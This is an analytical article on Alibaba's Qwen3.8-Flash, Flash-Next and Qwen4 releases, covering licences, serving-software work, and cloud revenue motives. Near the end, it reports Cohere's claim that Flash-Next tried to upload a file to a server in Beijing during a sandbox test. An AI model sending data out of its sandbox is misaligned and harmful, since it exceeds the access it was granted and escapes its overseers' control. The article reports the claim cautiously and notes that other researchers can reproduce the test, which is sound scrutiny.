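Qwen3-Next is the closest precedent for publishing an architecture early. It had 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and combined Gated DeltaNet with attention. Qwen3.5 followed five months later, and according to LMSYS, Qwen kept the combination through Qwen3.8. AlternativeTo's *Alibaba releases open-source Qwen3-Next model with 10x power* reported that Alibaba Cloud also offered Qwen3-Next, though the model had no separate commercial name like "Flash".

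The differences in features follow Alibaba's earlier practice with its Flash services. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had already listed the same two extras for Qwen3.5-Flash, a default context window of one million tokens and built-in tools. Alibaba had been selling Flash models this way since February, so these differences don't need an explanation specific to this release.

Alibaba did not always publish weights alongside a Flash service, though. It was selling a hosted Qwen3.7-Flash by July, but Qwen's list of open releases has no entry between Qwen3.6 in April and Qwen3.8 in August. Alibaba could apparently have kept Qwen3.8-Flash private too.

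Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max as a service first. It unveiled the model on 3 August, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches next-gen Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026), and published the weights nine days later. The downloadable version could not process images and reportedly lacked the service's context window of one million tokens. Vultr lists its native window as 262K tokens, which users can extend to about 1.01 million. Users could not restore image processing by changing a setting, whereas the downloadable Flash-Next can still process images and video.

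On 26 August, Alibaba for the first time launched a preview of a future architecture together with a commercial Flash model based on it. It also put a restrictive licence on a preview for the first time. Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both came under Apache 2.0.

Flash-Next was also much larger than the earlier downloadable counterparts of Flash services. At 16 bits, it takes up 360 gigabytes, compared with about 70 for a 35-billion-parameter model. Fewer people could run the full model themselves, so the hosted version mattered more to small developers than it had in the spring.

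### Preparing outside software for Qwen4

A model with a new architecture is of little use to people who download it until programs such as SGLang can run it efficiently. For Flash-Next, SGLang's developers had to write new code for sparse attention, the gated residual and the n-gram table.

The developers reduced the extra memory for the sparse attention index by 80% by not storing a separate index key for every earlier token. SGLang and Nvidia wrote a faster program for reading the gated residual's four branches. It cut the time for one small batch from 12.36 to 6.03 microseconds and raised the whole model's throughput by 7.6% in a test. A faster program for writing to the branches added about 5.5% in a separate test.

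LMSYS credits three Qwen engineers, along with staff from Nvidia and AMD. Software for a later model with the same components can reuse much of this work.

Alibaba can also benefit when outsiders improve SGLang, a free program for running AI models. At the September conference, it said its Qwen3.8 model had adapted SGLang to run the new Flash model on an unfamiliar chip from T-Head, Alibaba's chip business, and raised throughput by 96%. If Alibaba also uses SGLang for its paid service, outside improvements could lower its costs.

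The first downloadable Qwen4 model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, appeared on 4 December. It also combines linear attention (the family of methods that includes GDN) with sparse attention, and it has n-gram embeddings and multi-token prediction. TechNode reported that at launch it worked with vLLM and SGLang on servers and with llama.cpp, Ollama and MLX on personal computers. The August preview had given developers 100 days to work on these components.

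The preview left some of the preparation for Qwen4 unfinished. vLLM and SGLang needed special packages for the new model, according to a Hugging Face post quoted by the Japanese news site らぼまる in *Qwen4-35B-A3B、Hugging Faceに公開 マルチモーダルMoE* (2026), so the code from August evidently still needed changes.

Alibaba could also have prepared the main server programs in private. SGLang's developers had worked with Qwen before the public release, and a confidentiality agreement would have let them continue without anyone else seeing the weights. Publication mainly helps the many people who don't get early access, such as researchers, hobbyists and maintainers of small projects, so the explanation is still convincing as a reason for publishing. It does not explain the licence, because a ban on selling office assistants doesn't help engineers who write serving software.

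Qwen says the n-gram table suits chips with little memory, and TNW links this to the US export controls that limit Chinese companies' access to the best chips. The controls may help explain why Qwen chose the table, but a private model would gain the same advantage from it. Publishing the weights helps further only if outside engineers improve support for low-memory chips.

### Turning developers into cloud customers

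Free weights can also serve as advertising. A developer might try the model on a rented machine, build a product around it and later decide that running a server is too much trouble. Moving to Alibaba's API would then be easy, because private servers and QwenCloud can use the same API format.

Qwen promotes its paid products where downloaders will see them. On the model card, it recommends QwenCloud before describing the model. Its repository for the Qwen3.8 series lists its own Qwen Studio, Qoder, QwenWork and API before the instructions for running a model locally. Someone who keeps using the free weights can also become a customer by renting GPUs from Alibaba Cloud.

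Alibaba's cloud business was growing quickly, as these results for the quarter to 30 September 2026 show.

| Measure | Amount | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 60.97 billion yuan | +53% |
| Revenue from AI-related products | 17.92 billion yuan | At least doubled |
| Alibaba's capital spending | 50.48 billion yuan | +60% |

Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* reports that cloud revenue from outside customers rose 64%, and that Alibaba attributed much of the growth to increasing use of AI products. Yicai reports that free cash flow was negative 34.47 billion yuan, mainly because of spending on cloud infrastructure. Alibaba therefore has a growing market and a strong incentive to keep its servers in use.

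None of this shows that publishing Flash-Next brought in customers. Qwen3.8-Flash was on sale for at most 36 of the quarter's 92 days, and Alibaba's AI revenue had at least doubled year on year in each of the previous twelve quarters. The published figures do not separate Flash from other products.

The model's low price also makes a large direct contribution unlikely. One per cent of the quarter's AI revenue is about 179 million yuan. A long agent session in Beijing costs about 1.46 yuan when 95% of its input comes from the cache, so Flash would have needed

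179 million yuan / 1.46 yuan ≈ 123 million sessions

in those 36 days, or about 3.4 million a day. Customers who also buy storage, databases or larger models would be worth much more to Alibaba, but the company has not said how many people move from its free weights to those products. Download counts would not answer the question either, because a company can download a model, use it for years and never pay Alibaba.

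Some large users may do that. TNW notes that the information company Thomson Reuters built its own model on Qwen. This is good publicity for Alibaba but does not by itself bring in cloud revenue.

The licence is also badly suited to recruiting developers. Start-ups that make coding assistants use many tokens and would be valuable API customers, but they cannot build a commercial product on Flash-Next without a separate agreement. Apache 2.0 would have attracted more of them. Alibaba may well hope that downloaders become customers, but it gave up some potential customers for another goal.

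### Protecting the API and the office assistant

Companies need a separate licence to sell model access or work assistants, the two businesses in which Alibaba itself earns money from the model. Qwen gave Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples of work assistants.

Alibaba has good reason to worry about competition from other companies hosting the model. Another cloud company could download the weights, buy similar chips and offer the same answers without having paid for the training. If it charged slightly less, customers could easily switch. The extra features in Alibaba's service offer limited protection because a host can reproduce many of them. The licence offers much stronger protection against companies that comply with it.

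Protecting QwenWork is a particularly likely motive. Alibaba introduced Qwen3.8-Flash in QwenWork before the API was clearly available. In November it told investors that companies in many industries had adopted QwenWork and that the new version 2.0 would extend it from individuals to teams. Another company could use Alibaba's own Flash-Next to build a competing assistant.

Alibaba's treatment of Qwen4-Max also fits this explanation. Alibaba launched the new flagship on 16 November and kept its weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*), though customers can use it through QwenCloud, Qwen Studio, QwenWork and Qoder. Alibaba had released the previous flagship's weights within nine days, so it had become more protective of its best model.

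The release of Qwen4-35B-A3B suggests the opposite. Alibaba published that model under Apache 2.0, and some of its abilities match those of Qwen3.8-Flash, according to Yicai's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026). The Hugging Face post describes it as comparable to Flash-Next, or better on some tasks. Both assessments seem to come from Qwen, though Yicai's wording is more cautious. If they are right, a start-up that could not freely sell an assistant based on Flash-Next in August could build one of similar quality on the new model in December.

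Qwen had also published Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 twelve days before Flash-Next, so Alibaba is not trying to keep every useful model from its competitors.

Model size may explain these decisions. Alibaba released models with 27, 35 and 80 billion parameters under Apache 2.0 and those with 125 billion and 2.4 trillion under custom licences, and it did not publicly release Qwen4-Max. It may restrict the models that would be most valuable to rival cloud companies and use the smaller ones to attract developers. Another possible commercial motive is that Alibaba only wanted a head start and cared less about protecting Flash-Next once Qwen4 was ready. This would be easier to believe if Alibaba had also relaxed the licence on Flash-Next, but there is no sign that it has.

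### Separating an experimental design from a supported product

A simpler explanation is that Alibaba might have wanted enthusiasts to try an unproven architecture while paying customers used something more dependable. The models' names suggest this, as do Qwen's descriptions of Flash-Next as an experimental preview and Qwen3.8-Flash as the "official version" with "production features".

Alibaba probably considered the architecture ready for everyday work. It gave its office customers the same architecture in QwenWork on the evening of the release, before outsiders had time to report any faults, and added it to its API within about a day.

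Alibaba released Qwen4-Max more cautiously. It opened a limited preview on 11 November and made the model generally available five days later, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Alibaba does not appear to have announced a similar preview for Qwen3.8-Flash.

"Experimental" makes more sense as a warning that details of the design could change, and they did. Qwen4-35B-A3B accepts more than a million tokens without adjustment, and Hugging Face classifies it as a new type of model. Programmers who wrote code for Flash-Next could not assume that the same code would run Qwen4.

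Alibaba fixes faults in the managed service, while people who run the weights have to fix faults themselves. That is a reason to sell a managed version, but it would apply equally to a well-tested architecture. This explanation has the least support of the four.

### What Alibaba did with Qwen4

Open weights let outsiders examine a model in ways that its developer may not welcome. Stan reports that in October Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells competing models, said Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandbox test. One reported attempt does not show how often this happens, what caused it or whether the paid service would do the same, but other researchers can try to reproduce the result on the same weights.

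Alibaba emphasized safety when it launched Qwen4-Max three weeks later. It said it had removed training data meant to make the model better at cyberattacks, kept data for defensive work such as fixing software flaws, and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Stan connects these changes with the scrutiny of earlier Qwen models, though Alibaba must have prepared at least some of them before Cohere's announcement.

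Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as Qwen3.8-Max, and accepts up to one million tokens. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, about ten times the international prices of Qwen3.8-Flash. On Alibaba's own Work360 test, the average cost of a task fell from 26.58 yuan with Qwen3.8-Max to 11.16 yuan with Qwen4-Max, partly because of lower prices and partly because Qwen4-Max used fewer tokens. Qwen4-Max is closed, but Alibaba said at its launch that it would release smaller Qwen4 models openly.

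Alibaba did so with Qwen4-35B-A3B less than three weeks later. It again offers a hosted version, but the hosted and downloadable versions are much more alike than the two Flash models are.

| | Qwen3.8-Flash and Flash-Next | Qwen4-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Different for the service and the weights | The same for both |
| Native window of the weights | 262,144 tokens | More than one million tokens |
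| Official built-in tools | Service only | Service only |
| Licence on the weights | Qwen Community License 1.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Stored parameters | About 180 billion | 57 billion |

Qwen's new model card, as quoted in らぼまる's *Qwen4-35B-A3B、Hugging Faceに公開 MoEで高速推論* (2026), states that the API serves Qwen4-35B-A3B as `qwen4-35b-a3b`, with extra features such as official tools. Using one name avoids the confusion that the August launch caused. It also suggests that customers get the published weights, which the wording "based on" left uncertain for Qwen3.8-Flash.

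Qwen kept the n-gram table and apparently made it larger relative to the rest of the model. Qwen's Hugging Face page lists 57 billion parameters, 35 billion of them in the main language model. Most of the other 22 billion are probably in the table. Those 22 billion equal about 63% of the main model's parameters, compared with 44% for the table and multi-token prediction in Flash-Next.

The weights are also much easier to run. At 16 bits they take up about 114 gigabytes, less than a third of the size of Flash-Next's weights, and a four-bit copy would need roughly 29 gigabytes. Within days of the release, the model had about 2,440 likes and 46 discussions on Hugging Face, which are an early sign of interest but don't measure use.

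Alibaba therefore kept the architecture but changed how it divides its releases. With Qwen4, the main division so far is between a closed flagship and a small model that anyone can use commercially. As far as its announcements show, Alibaba had not released a Qwen4 Flash model to succeed Qwen3.8-Flash by early December, so it is not yet known how an open model of that size would be licensed. Alibaba plans to scale later versions, including Qwen4.5 and Qwen5, to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, such models would take up 10 to 20 terabytes, so few outsiders could run them even under a permissive licence.
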